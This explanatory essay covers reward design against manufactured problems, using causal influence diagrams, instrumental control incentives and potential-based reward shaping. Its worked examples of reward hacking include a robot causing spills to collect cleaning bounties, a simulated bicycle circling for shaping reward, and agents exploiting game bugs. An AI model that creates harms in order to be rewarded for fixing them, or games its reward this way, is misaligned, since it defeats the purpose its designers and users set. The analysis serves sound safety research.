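# Path-specific objectives and causal influence diagrams against manufactured problems

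## What a manufactured problem is, and how causal diagrams describe one

A reward for remedying harm depends on there being harm to remedy. A cleaning robot that gets a point for every spill it mops up gets nothing in a house where nobody spills, and a repair firm that charges per fault has no income from a building without faults. If the robot or the firm can influence the number of spills or faults, this incentive gives it a reason to prefer more of them.

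A manufactured problem is a harm that an agent causes, or lets happen, because it gains from remedying it. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a person, a company, or a computer program whose training adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward. A robot that drops a cup by accident and then mops the floor has not manufactured a problem, even though it is rewarded for mopping. The test is counterfactual. If the cup would still have fallen without the reward for mopping, the spill was not manufactured. The agent does not have to intend the harm. A program that stumbled on spilling and then mopping during training, and earned more reward that way than by mopping alone, will tend to repeat the sequence even if nothing inside it resembles a plan.

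An agent can gain from a harm in three ways. It can cause the harm, as when the robot tips over a bucket. It can fail to prevent a harm that was coming anyway, as when the robot could easily push a glass back from the edge of a table but waits. Or it can prolong a harm that already exists, by mopping slowly when it is paid by the hour, or by letting a small leak grow when the fee rises with the damage.

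No single check catches all three problems. Comparing events with what would have happened had the robot stood still catches the tipped bucket. It misses the glass, because the robot did stand still, so that case has to be compared with something the robot could have done instead. An old pipe may have started the leak, in which case the robot contributed only the extra week of dripping. Under a rule that withholds reward from whoever started the harm, the robot would still earn reward for that week.

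Each of these comparisons sets what happened against what would have happened under different conduct. Structural causal models give such statements an exact meaning.

### Models of what would have happened

A structural causal model, in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it, has a function for every variable of interest:

$$V = f_V(\mathrm{Pa}_V, \mathcal{E}_V)$$

$\mathrm{Pa}_V$, the "parents" of $V$, are the variables in the model that directly influence it. $\mathcal{E}_V$ is a background, or exogenous, variable that stands for everything the model leaves out. The exogenous variables are independent of one another, and their probability distribution supplies all the randomness. Once their values are set, applying the functions in order determines every other variable, so the functions cannot form a cycle.

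*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a lecturer who is considering putting a lecture online. Whether the lecture is online ($L$) affects test performance ($T$) both directly and through attendance ($A$). Let $L = 1$ mean online and $L = 0$ mean in the room only. With invented numbers, and leaving out the exogenous variables for simplicity, attendance in per cent is $A = 80 - 30L$ and the average score is $T = 40 + 0.5A + 10L$. Putting the lecture online lowers scores by reducing attendance but raises them by letting students replay the hard parts.

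An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$. $X$ then no longer depends on the variables that normally influence it, and everything that $X$ influences changes accordingly. The value that another variable takes under the intervention is called its potential response. For example, $T_1$ is the score that would result from putting the lecture online, $do(L = 1)$.

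One potential response can also be nested inside another. Carey and colleagues consider the score that would result if going online affected the students only through attendance. This score is $T_{A_1}$, where the lecture stays in the room but attendance is what it would have been if the lecture were online.

| Quantity | Lecture | Attendance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$, no intervention | in the room | 80 | 80 |
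| $T_1$, lecture put online | online | 50 | 75 |
| $T_{A_1}$, only attendance responds | in the room | 50 | 65 |

Going online causes a net loss of 5 points. The nested quantity separates this into a loss of 15 points through attendance and a direct gain of 10 points. The last row is calculated from the model, so no lecture need ever take place under its conditions, but the result is only as good as the model's functions. Path-specific objectives score an action only by its effects along approved causal routes, so they depend on being able to separate one route from another.

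Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses Pearl's example of an alarm that can be set off by a burglar or a small earthquake, and which prompts a call from the security company. Somebody who hears the alarm has reason to suspect a burglar, but setting it off by hand brings the phone call without making a burglary any more likely.

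### Adding a decision-maker

A structural causal model cannot represent a choice, because it already specifies a function for every variable. Influence diagrams, which decision analysts developed in the 1980s to help people make good decisions, can represent choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do when its training optimises a given objective.

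A causal influence diagram (CID) is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point. Each arrow stands for a causal influence. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, and utility nodes are the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximize. All other variables are structure nodes, which some papers call chance nodes. In an example from the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, a program recommends a daily calorie intake. The recommendation is the decision node, the user's fitness is the utility node, and physical activity and the step count on a fitness tracker are structure nodes. Activity influences both the step count and fitness, and the recommendation influences fitness.

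One more arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation. Arrows into a decision are information links, which show the information the agent has when it chooses. The program has no information link from physical activity because it cannot measure it directly, so it has to use steps as a stand-in.

A directed path is a route through the graph that follows the arrows forward. For example, a directed path leads from physical activity through the step count and the recommendation to fitness. Because no directed path leads from the recommendation to physical activity, the program in this diagram cannot affect how much people exercise. A designer might well doubt that, since people who eat less may also move less. If they do, the diagram is missing an arrow, and any conclusion that relies on there being no such path fails.

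Everitt, Fox and colleagues use rain to explain the direction of causal arrows in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. Rain and wet ground are each evidence of the other, but influence runs only from rain to wet ground, so hosing the ground does not bring rain. An agent can therefore affect a variable only if a directed path leads to it from the agent's decision. The test for an instrumental control incentive, an agent's incentive to influence a variable as a means to its utility, checks for such paths. The formalism is still in use. *MONA* (2025) applies the path test to a method of training agents on multi-step tasks, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs to formalise the problem of getting a system to reveal what it knows.

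A CID has no numbers in it. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds a function for every node except the decisions, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. The agent supplies the missing function, called its policy, which takes the values of the variables that have information links into the decision, plus possibly a random element, and returns a choice. With the policy in place, the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and potential responses work as before. An optimal policy maximizes expected total utility.

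Models that share a causal diagram can have different optimal policies. Suppose the lecturer's choice is a decision node and the average score is the utility. With the numbers above, the optimal policy is to stay in the room, which yields 80 points against 75 for going online. If replaying the lecture were worth 20 points instead of 10, going online would yield 85 and become optimal, but the diagram would be the same. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learning agent in practice rarely has the full model and has to work from the assumptions in the diagram. A missing path is enough to rule out influence, but if there is a path, the numbers are needed to work out how strong the influence is and whether using it would increase the utility.

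In the repair firm's diagram, the decision $D$ is the firm's conduct in the building. Conduct and ordinary wear both influence the number of faults, $F$. Faults lead to repairs, and repairs lead to the fee, $U$. The firm can profit from faults it causes through the directed path from $D$ through $F$ to $U$. The same path applies when the firm skips cheap maintenance and lets faults develop, so the diagram alone cannot distinguish causing faults from failing to prevent them. Potential responses distinguish the two. The firm causes faults if $F_{\text{careless}}$ exceeds $F_{\text{idle}}$, and it fails to prevent them if it stays idle although $F_{\text{maintain}}$ would have been lower. The diagram can represent prolonging a fault only if it has a separate node for how long a fault lasts.

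A manufactured problem involves at least two steps, the harm and the repair, but most of the theory covers a single decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways around this. One is to fix the policy for every decision but one. In the diagram just described, the firm repairs whatever fault it finds, and only its earlier conduct is left to choose. The other is to treat the whole multi-step policy as one decision. This works when there is only one agent, but the analyst can then no longer tell which step an incentive belongs to, which is usually what one wants to know about a manufactured problem.

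### Why the arrows must be causal

Incentives can't be read from data alone. Suppose that, in the repair firm example, a building's records cover 100 weeks. In 40 of them the firm visited and there was a fault, in 40 there was neither, in 10 there was a visit but no fault, and in 10 there was a fault but no visit. Visits and faults are correlated, with a fault in 80 per cent of the weeks with a visit and 20 per cent of the weeks without one.

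Two stories fit these records equally well. In the first, faults come from wear and the caretaker usually calls the firm, so the arrow runs from faults to visits. In the second, technicians often damage something while they are in the building, so the arrow runs from visits to faults. Suppose the firm now visits every week and collects a fee for each fault it repairs. In the first story, there are still 50 faults in 100 weeks, but the firm repairs all 50 instead of 40. In the second, there are 80 faults, and it repairs all of them. The fee therefore pays for better service if the first story is true, but for damage if the second is. Sending technicians in on randomly chosen weeks would show which story is true, because that is an intervention, while collecting more weeks of the same records would not.

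Some questions about a decision-maker can be answered without reading the diagram's arrows as causal. Influence diagrams in general carry no causal meaning, and *Agent Incentives* notes that its results on which observations are worth having hold without it. For the program that recommends calories, the step count only has to carry information about activity. The paper's results on what an agent would influence do need causal arrows, because they concern what happens to utility when somebody changes a variable. Older work on influence diagrams often required a causal reading only for the variables downstream of a decision.

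*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves that designing decision rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as causal discovery. Its running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who know this contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the screening rule encourages improvement. If instead skill leads people to contribute, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without changing their skill, which the paper calls gaming. Formally, the improvement that a rule encourages is the average skill after applicants have adapted to it minus the average skill before. The proof is by reduction, since anyone with a general procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement could use it, over a series of design problems,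 to discover the causal graph. No reliable way of designing such rules can therefore avoid the causal question.

It is less certain how far this carries over to repair, because the theorem is about classifiers and the people they classify. Everitt, Fox and colleagues hold that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without a causal model, but they leave extending the theorem to other types for future work. The repair firm's records suggest that the difficulty carries over, at least where the only evidence is a correlation between the harm and the repairer's presence.

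Miller and colleagues also show why a correct graph is not enough to tell whether a rule will encourage gaming. In one of their examples, a feature $X$ raises the quality $Y$, which in turn raises a second feature $Z$, and the rule rewards only $Z$. The rule can still improve quality, even though changing $Z$ directly does nothing for $Y$. If raising $X$ and $Z$ together takes less effort than raising $Z$ alone, people will raise both. A fee per repair, by contrast, can encourage a repair firm to break things. It does little damage where breaking things is difficult or easy to detect, but a great deal where breaking them costs the firm less than waiting for them to break.

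A designer who rewards an agent for repairing harm needs to know whether the same objective can also keep the agent from gaining by the harm and deter it from causing the harm. Removing the gain is easy to confuse with deterrence. Suppose a designer makes the cleaning robot's total reward exactly the same whether or not there is a spill. The robot then has no reason to tip over the bucket, but it also has no reason to steer around a bucket that stands on the shortest way to the next room.

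## The cleaning robot that makes its own mess

The robot that dirties a floor in order to clean it goes back at least to a footnote in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). Russell and Norvig explain that a designer needs a performance measure, an outside standard for how well an agent has done. For an agent that vacuums a floor, a plausible measure is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In the footnote, they warn that some clever agent will then bring in a load of dirt each morning, quickly clean it up, and score well. They add that the designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but weighing dirt is easier.

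*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways a fictional office-cleaning robot could go wrong. If it earns reward for not seeing any messes, it might close its eyes. If it earns reward for cleaning messes, it "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". The paper classes both as reward hacking, in which an agent meets the literal terms of its objective but defeats the purpose.

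A second camera on the ceiling that counted the remaining messes would show that the robot with its eyes closed had cleaned nothing, but it would not catch the robot that creates work, because every mess that robot claims to have cleaned was real and is now gone. Measuring cleaning more accurately therefore does not help with the second failure. The designer has to find out where the messes came from, or what would have happened without the robot.

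Amodei and colleagues write "intentionally", but a problem can be manufactured without intent. Both sources contain thought experiments, without calculating when making a mess would benefit the robot. That depends on what the robot would give up and on the probabilities involved, so an example needs values for both.

### The spill example

The spill example has two steps. At step 1, the robot either waits, which carries no penalty, or causes a spill, which carries a penalty of 1 for the time and energy used. If it waits, a spill happens anyway with probability 0.1. At step 2, the robot may clean up any spill, which carries a penalty of 2 and earns a bounty of 10.

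We can solve this by working backward from the end. At step 2, cleaning a spill yields 10 − 2 = 8 and leaving it yields 0, so the robot cleans. At step 1, a spill is therefore worth 8 to the robot, wherever it came from.

| Choice at step 1 | Cost of the choice | Chance of a spill | Net gain per spill | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Cause a spill | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

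Causing the spill is worth 7 and waiting is worth 0.8. Over 100 rounds, a robot that waits would clean about 10 spills and collect about 100 in bounties. A robot that causes spills would clean 100 and collect 1,000. The floor ends up clean either way, but with the second robot the household pays ten times as much and has about 90 extra spills.

A cap on total reward, one of the remedies Amodei and colleagues list, would limit the damage without removing the incentive to cause spills. Suppose the household rewards the robot for cleaning at most 20 spills in 100 rounds. Accidents will account for about half of those, and the robot still gains 7 for each spill it causes until it reaches the cap.

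The causal influence diagram (CID) for step 1 is mostly a chain:

$$D \to S \to C \to B$$

$D$ is the robot's choice at step 1, $S$ is whether there is a spill, $C$ is whether the robot cleans one up, and $B$ is the bounty, which is a utility node. Two more utility nodes represent the cost of causing a spill, which has an arrow from $D$, and the cost of cleaning, which has an arrow from $C$. Suppose that all accidental spills come from a leaking pipe, $L$, behind a wall. The pipe has an arrow into $S$ and no incoming arrows, because nothing the robot does affects it.

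Cleaning is really a second decision, so the best conduct at step 2 goes into the model as a fixed function, which makes $C$ an ordinary node. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the functions are

$$S = \max(D, L), \qquad C = S, \qquad U = 10C - 2C - D$$

where $L$ equals 1 with probability 0.1 and $U$ is the total utility.

### What control of a variable would be worth

Decision analysts have long asked how much a decision-maker would gain by being able to set some uncertain quantity. They call this the value of control, and one definition, which Everitt and colleagues quote in their 2019 paper, is the most that somebody should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to do the setting. A variable $X$ has a positive value of control if

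$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}]$$

The left side is the best expected utility that any policy $\pi$ can reach with the world as it is. On the right side, the agent also picks a new function $g^X$ for the variable, which may use the same inputs as the old one. The value of control is the difference between the two sides.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing which side of a hidden fair coin is up, and so expects 0.5. A player who could also place the coin would put it heads up, guess heads and earn 1, so control of the coin is worth an extra 0.5.

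Without a wizard, the cleaning robot's best expected utility is 7. If a wizard guaranteed a spill, the robot could wait and get 8, because it would avoid the loss of 1 from making the spill itself. Control of the spill is therefore worth 1, and so is control of the pipe, because a pipe that always leaks produces the same spill. These values are low only because the robot can make spills itself with little loss of utility. If somebody bolted the bucket to the floor, so that the robot could only wait, its best expected utility would fall to 0.8 and control of the pipe would be worth 7.2.

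To test graphically whether controlling a variable $X$ can have positive value, the analyst first removes the information links that cannot help the decision, which leaves a graph called the minimal reduction, and then checks it for a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. In the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and noticing whether his newspaper has come. The newspaper carries no information about the grass, so the analyst removes its link to his decision. That leaves no path from the newspaper to the grass, so he has nothing to gain by controlling the newspaper. The forecast keeps its link, and he would gain from controlling it in the sense of making it more accurate, so the path in this test may run through the decision itself.

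### What the robot has an incentive to influence

Mr Jones would also gain from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler does not affect it. To predict behaviour, an analyst needs a concept that covers only what the agent can reach. An instrumental control incentive (ICI) on $X$ exists, in *Agent Incentives*, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is a decision $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

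Here $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is whatever the agent has observed when it chooses. $U_{X_d}$ is a nested potential response, like the test score in the lecture example: the utility that would result if $X$ took the value it would have under decision $d$ while the agent's actual decision determined everything else. Everitt and colleagues describe this setup as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone changes the utility, there is an ICI on $X$.

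In the spill example the optimal choice is to spill, so both copies start at "spill" and the robot expects 7. Now switch only the copy that acts through $S$ to "wait". The robot still pays 1 for tipping the bucket, but the floor gets wet only if the pipe leaks:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{S_{\text{wait}}}] = -1 + 0.1 \times 8 = -0.2$$

Since −0.2 differs from 7, the robot has an ICI on the spill. The difference, 7.2, is the part of the choice's effect on utility that goes through the spill. Statisticians call an effect through an intermediate variable a natural indirect effect. Spilling also directly lowers utility by 1, so it beats waiting by 6.2 overall.

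For the pipe, $L$ is the same in the first copy whether the robot waits or spills, so $U_{L_d}$ equals $U$ for every $d$. The robot therefore has no ICI on the pipe, even though it would benefit from controlling it.

The graphical criterion for an ICI on $X$ is a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. At step 1, the spill meets this criterion, as do the cleaning and the bounty that follow it in the chain. A designer who wants the robot to clean might welcome an incentive to influence cleaning, but at this step the robot can influence cleaning only through the spill. At step 2, the decision is whether to clean. The spill is upstream of that decision, so no path leads back to it and the robot has no ICI on it. The incentive to manufacture the problem therefore exists only at step 1, before there is anything to clean.

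The inequality in the definition only requires the two expected utilities to differ, and either one can be larger. If we remove the bounty and the cleaning and fine the robot 10 for every spill, it waits and expects to lose 1. Switching only the copy that acts through the spill would raise the expected loss to 10, so there is still an ICI on the spill, but it is now an incentive to prevent the spill. An ICI therefore isn't a fault in itself. It shows that the agent's objective depends on a variable the agent can influence, and the designer still has to work out which way the agent would try to change it.

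This matters for a remedy that Amodei and colleagues call variable indifference, in which an agent optimises some variables without trying to influence others. In the terms used here, a robot indifferent to spills has no ICI on them, either to cause or to prevent them.

### What the robot has an incentive to respond to

The ICI covers the variables that an agent's decision affects. A response incentive covers those that affect its decision. A policy responds to $X$ if some intervention would change the choice, that is, if for some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the background variables

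$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

A response incentive on $X$ means that every optimal policy responds to $X$. The graphical criterion is a directed path from $X$ to the decision in the minimal reduction.

In the spill example so far, the robot observes nothing before step 1, so it has no response incentive on any variable. Suppose it now has a sensor that detects whether the pipe is leaking. If the pipe is leaking, a spill is coming anyway, so the robot does best to wait and get 8 without the penalty for tipping the bucket. If the pipe is dry, waiting gets it nothing and spilling gets it 7. Its expected utility rises slightly, to 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.1. Every optimal policy now depends on the pipe, so the robot has a response incentive on the pipe but still no ICI on it.

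This pattern would also be useful evidence, because a clumsy robot would knock over buckets about as often whether the pipe was running or dry. If somebody opened and closed the pipe at random and the robot caused spills only when the pipe was dry, clumsiness would be a poor explanation.

Whether a response incentive is welcome depends on the variable. Everitt and colleagues want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button. They are less happy with a program that predicts students' university grades and has a response incentive on race. In their example, race influences which high school a student attends. Removing the high school from the program's inputs removes that incentive but makes the program somewhat less accurate, because the school helps predict grades. Removing the robot's pipe sensor would lower its score by 0.1 and be worse for the household, because the robot would then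 cause a spill in every round.

### What the graph alone can settle

All of these graphical tests are sound and complete, as Carey defines those terms. A test is sound if any incentive it rules out for a graph is absent from every decision problem with that graph. It is complete if any incentive it fails to rule out is present in at least one decision problem with that graph, which may not be the one being analyzed.

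Soundness for the ICI has a short proof. If no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$, then $X_d = X$ whatever the agent does, as with the pipe. If no directed path leads from $X$ to a utility node, setting $X$ does not change the utility. In both cases $U_{X_d} = U$, so the inequality fails.

To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues construct a suitable problem for any graph with a path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. Every variable is either 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all others are always 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1. Feeding a 0 through $X$ would reduce the utility to 0, so there is an ICI on $X$.

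Real problems can behave quite differently from the constructed one. If only the bounty in the spill example changes, the graph stays the same, but the robot's incentives and behavior change.

| Bounty | Best conduct at step 2 | Waiting is worth | Spilling is worth | ICI on the spill? | Does the robot cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leave the spill | 0 | −1 | no | no |
| 3 | clean it | 0.1 | 0 | yes | no |
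| 10 | clean it | 0.8 | 7 | yes | yes |

With a bounty of 1, cleaning would lose money. The robot leaves spills alone, so they make no difference to its utility and there is no ICI. With a bounty of 3, a spill is worth 1 to the robot. A spill that cost nothing to cause would raise its expected utility from 0.1 to 1, which is enough for an ICI. But causing the spill costs as much as it brings in, so the robot waits. The incentive leads to a manufactured problem only in the last row.

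The dividing line follows from the numbers. Causing a spill gains the robot something only in the nine rounds out of ten in which the pipe would not have leaked, so with a bounty of $b$ it pays when

$$0.9\,(b - 2) > 1$$

which means a bounty above about 3.11. The robot cleans for any bounty above 2, so a household that knew all the numbers could pay 3 and get spills cleaned without getting extra ones. The margin comes entirely from the robot's cost of causing a spill. If the robot finds a way to tip the bucket at no cost while passing, every bounty large enough to pay for cleaning is also large enough to pay for spilling.

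In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph can overestimate incentives. They cite Christopher Meek's 1995 theorem that variables a causal graph allows to be dependent are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and they think something similar probably holds for incentives. The spill example gives some reason for doubt. The robot stops cleaning altogether at any bounty below 2, so the ICI disappears across a whole range of values, not just in rare cases. *Agent Incentives* also acknowledges that the graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

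### How the terms changed

The original papers use several names for these ideas. The oldest, "value of control", dates from the 1980s. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive". They rejected "control incentive" because they thought an incentive to control something should predict what an agent does, so the term should apply only to variables downstream of a decision. "Intervention" suggested a change from outside the model, so it fitted the leaking pipe as well as the spill.

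A year later Carey and colleagues, including Everitt, argued that this concept overstated the incentives that shape behaviour. A chess program, for example, would gain if the other player resigned at once, so it has an intervention incentive on the resignation even if it can do nothing to cause one. They introduced the narrower concept, which is built on the nested potential response, and called it a "control incentive", a name the 2019 paper had reserved. They made a similar change to the concept that covers information. Under the 2019 paper's definition, an agent has an "observation incentive" for anything it would gain by knowing, so a pilot has one for the altitude even when the sensors are beyond repair. The response incentive requires that the information can reach the decision.

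In 2021 Everitt and colleagues added the word "instrumental", because the agent controls the variable as a tool for gaining utility, and went back to "value of control" for the broader idea. The inequality stayed the same, and it doesn't cover side effects. If the robot's wheels leave marks on the way to the bucket, every optimal policy marks the floor, but there is no ICI on the marks as long as they affect neither the bounty nor the costs. Carey's separate term, "impact incentive", also covers such side effects.

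The change of name can mislead readers, because a 2019 result about intervention incentives applies to the pipe but a 2021 result about ICIs does not.

### Where the analysis can go wrong

The definitions above cover one decision at a time, so whether the robot has an ICI depends on the policy the analyst assumes for its other decisions. At step 1, the robot has an ICI on the spill because the analyst assumes it will clean at step 2. If the analyst assumed it never cleans, the ICI would disappear.

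The same happens in the other direction. Suppose step 2 is the decision, the robot's behavior at step 1 is fixed, and mopping a dry floor costs 2 and earns nothing, which adds an arrow from the spill to the bounty. If the robot always waits at step 1, it does best to look before it mops, so there is a response incentive on the spill. If it always causes a spill at step 1, there is always something to mop, so mopping without looking is just as good and the response incentive disappears.

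Fixed policies are also a poor model of people. A household that sees ten times as many spills may stop paying for them. Everitt and colleagues suggest relying on the single-decision test only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change under study, and they describe a case in which ignoring this condition hides an incentive. In actor-critic training, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores each one by predicting the reward that will follow. The actor's utility is this score, which depends on the action, but no path runs from the action through the state of the world to the score. The test therefore correctly shows no ICI on the state. The actor still behaves as if it had one, because the critic learns its scores from the rewards that actually follow.

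A cleaning robot trained in this way could learn to tip over the bucket even though the diagram of its single decision shows no path through the spill. The soundness proof still correctly rules out an ICI as defined, but here that definition does not cover the behaviour that worries the designer.

The theory also assumes that the agent chooses optimally. Everitt and colleagues (2019) call this assumption almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that more capable agents approach. An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well. With a bounty of 10, waiting beats spilling only if accidents happen in more than 87.5 per cent of rounds. A robot that wrongly believed the rate was that high would behave well and leave the bucket alone, but might start tipping it over once it learned the true rate.

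This approach depends on having the right graph. *Agent Incentives* notes, reassuringly, that many causal relationships follow from the design itself. For example, whoever sets up the bounty knows that cleaning leads to it. The arrows between the robot and the rest of the house are harder to be sure of, and they may change. Once a bucket is empty, the robot can no longer use it to cause a spill. Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies, variables that stand in for one another. If a designer removes the incentive to influence spills but still rewards drying wet floors, the robot will tip over the same bucket to create a wet floor it can dry.

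A missing arrow is most dangerous when a variable has a high value of control and the graph shows no way to reach it. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues pointed to the video game *Super Mario World*, where the right sequence of moves makes the console run arbitrary code. A diagram of the game as its designers understood it would have no arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score. The pipe behind the wall could be a similar case. If the robot can shake the pipe loose by bumping into the wall, and loses less than 1 by doing so, it does better that way than by tipping over the bucket.

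## The bicycle that rode in circles for reward

The cleaning robot is hypothetical, but in the late 1990s a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle did much the same thing. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The program had to keep the bicycle balanced and ride it to a goal, which *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) places 1,000 metres from the start.

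Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes how a program learned only to balance a bicycle. At each time step the program received the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the position and movement of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. In the first 151 rounds of one run the longest ride was 7 metres, and on average the program fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

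Feedback this sparse would not have worked for the drive to the goal, because a beginner would almost never cover a kilometre in the right direction by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the program along the way for driving towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not punish it for driving away. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their account that the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

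Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward was proportional to the distance gained toward a goal 1,000 metres from the start. If the bicycle circles the start at a radius of 50 metres, its distance from the goal varies between 950 and 1,050 metres. It earns reward for the 100 metres it gains in half of each lap and loses nothing for moving back in the other half. After ten laps it has earned as much as it would have by riding all the way to the goal, and it can carry on. Each lap is 314 metres long, so a straight ride would still earn about three times as much per metre, and circling earns more in total only because it never has to end. A program that can barely steer is also likely to ride in a circle before it manages a straight line. Either reason would be enough to explain the circling.

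In this case, the distance to the goal is the problem and closing it is the remedy. Riding away from the goal gave the bicycle more distance to close.

*Examples of AI's behaving badly* reports similar trouble with a soccer robot that David Andre and Astro Teller were training. Possession matters in soccer, so they rewarded the robot for touching the ball. But once the robot is touching the ball, it has to lose contact before it can touch it again. DeepMind (2020) describes a related case in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, where a reward for hitting green blocks along the track made it optimal to go in circles instead of finishing the race. This reward has the same weakness, because it is given for an event that can recur whether or not the boat gets nearer the finish. However, the boat has not manufactured a problem, because it does not have to undo anything to earn the reward again.

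### Rewarding changes of state

An obvious fix for the bicycle is to penalize riding away from the goal by as much as riding towards it is rewarded. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the general form of this fix in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each transition. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for every step the agent waits for it.

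The designer first picks a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the bicycle, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), riding 100 metres closer earns 100 and riding back loses 100. Over a route through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, every potential except the last and the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

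$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In a loop, the last state is also the first, and the sum is zero whatever happens in between.

Klassen works through a small version with a row of positions leading to a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If every step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gains 2 and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1, so the bicycle can always earn more by doing it once more before finishing. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 from each position to the next, a step back loses 4. Going forward and back then loses 2, the same as with no bonus.

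The factor $\gamma$ in the formula corrects for delay. Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step, so $\gamma = 0.9$. If the extra reward were the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, moving from $\Phi = 0$ to $\Phi = 3$ would earn 3 now, and moving back would lose 3 one step later, which is worth only 2.7 now. The bicycle would gain 0.3 on the round trip. With $\gamma$ in the formula, moving up earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which the later loss cancels.

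The theorem of Ng and colleagues guarantees that adding a potential-based reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it, and the other way round. The proof uses the quantity $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

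$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the problem with the extra reward, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. The extra reward therefore lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action is still the best. It also lowers the value of every policy in that state by $\Phi(s)$, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

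Shaping that does not change the optimal policy is useful because it helps the learner find that policy. The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, because the learner would then have nothing left to work out about the future, but designers have to estimate that value. In one test by Ng and colleagues, which Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid in which each move succeeds with probability 0.8. The potential is minus the approximate number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested potential-based shaping on a robot learning to walk and found it much more robust than ordinary shaping, which made the rewards easier to tune.

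Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of extra reward may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. This does not always happen. The bounty of 3 in the spill example is not potential-based, yet it does not make spills worth causing. *Reward Shaping*, which traces part of the result back to work by Porteus in 1975, points out that the converse relies on an assumption about the possible transitions between states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies.

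### Charging for the spill

If a floor with a spill has a potential of −10 and a clean floor has a potential of 0, without discounting, the robot loses 10 whenever a spill appears and earns 10 whenever it cleans one up. The rest of the spill example is unchanged.

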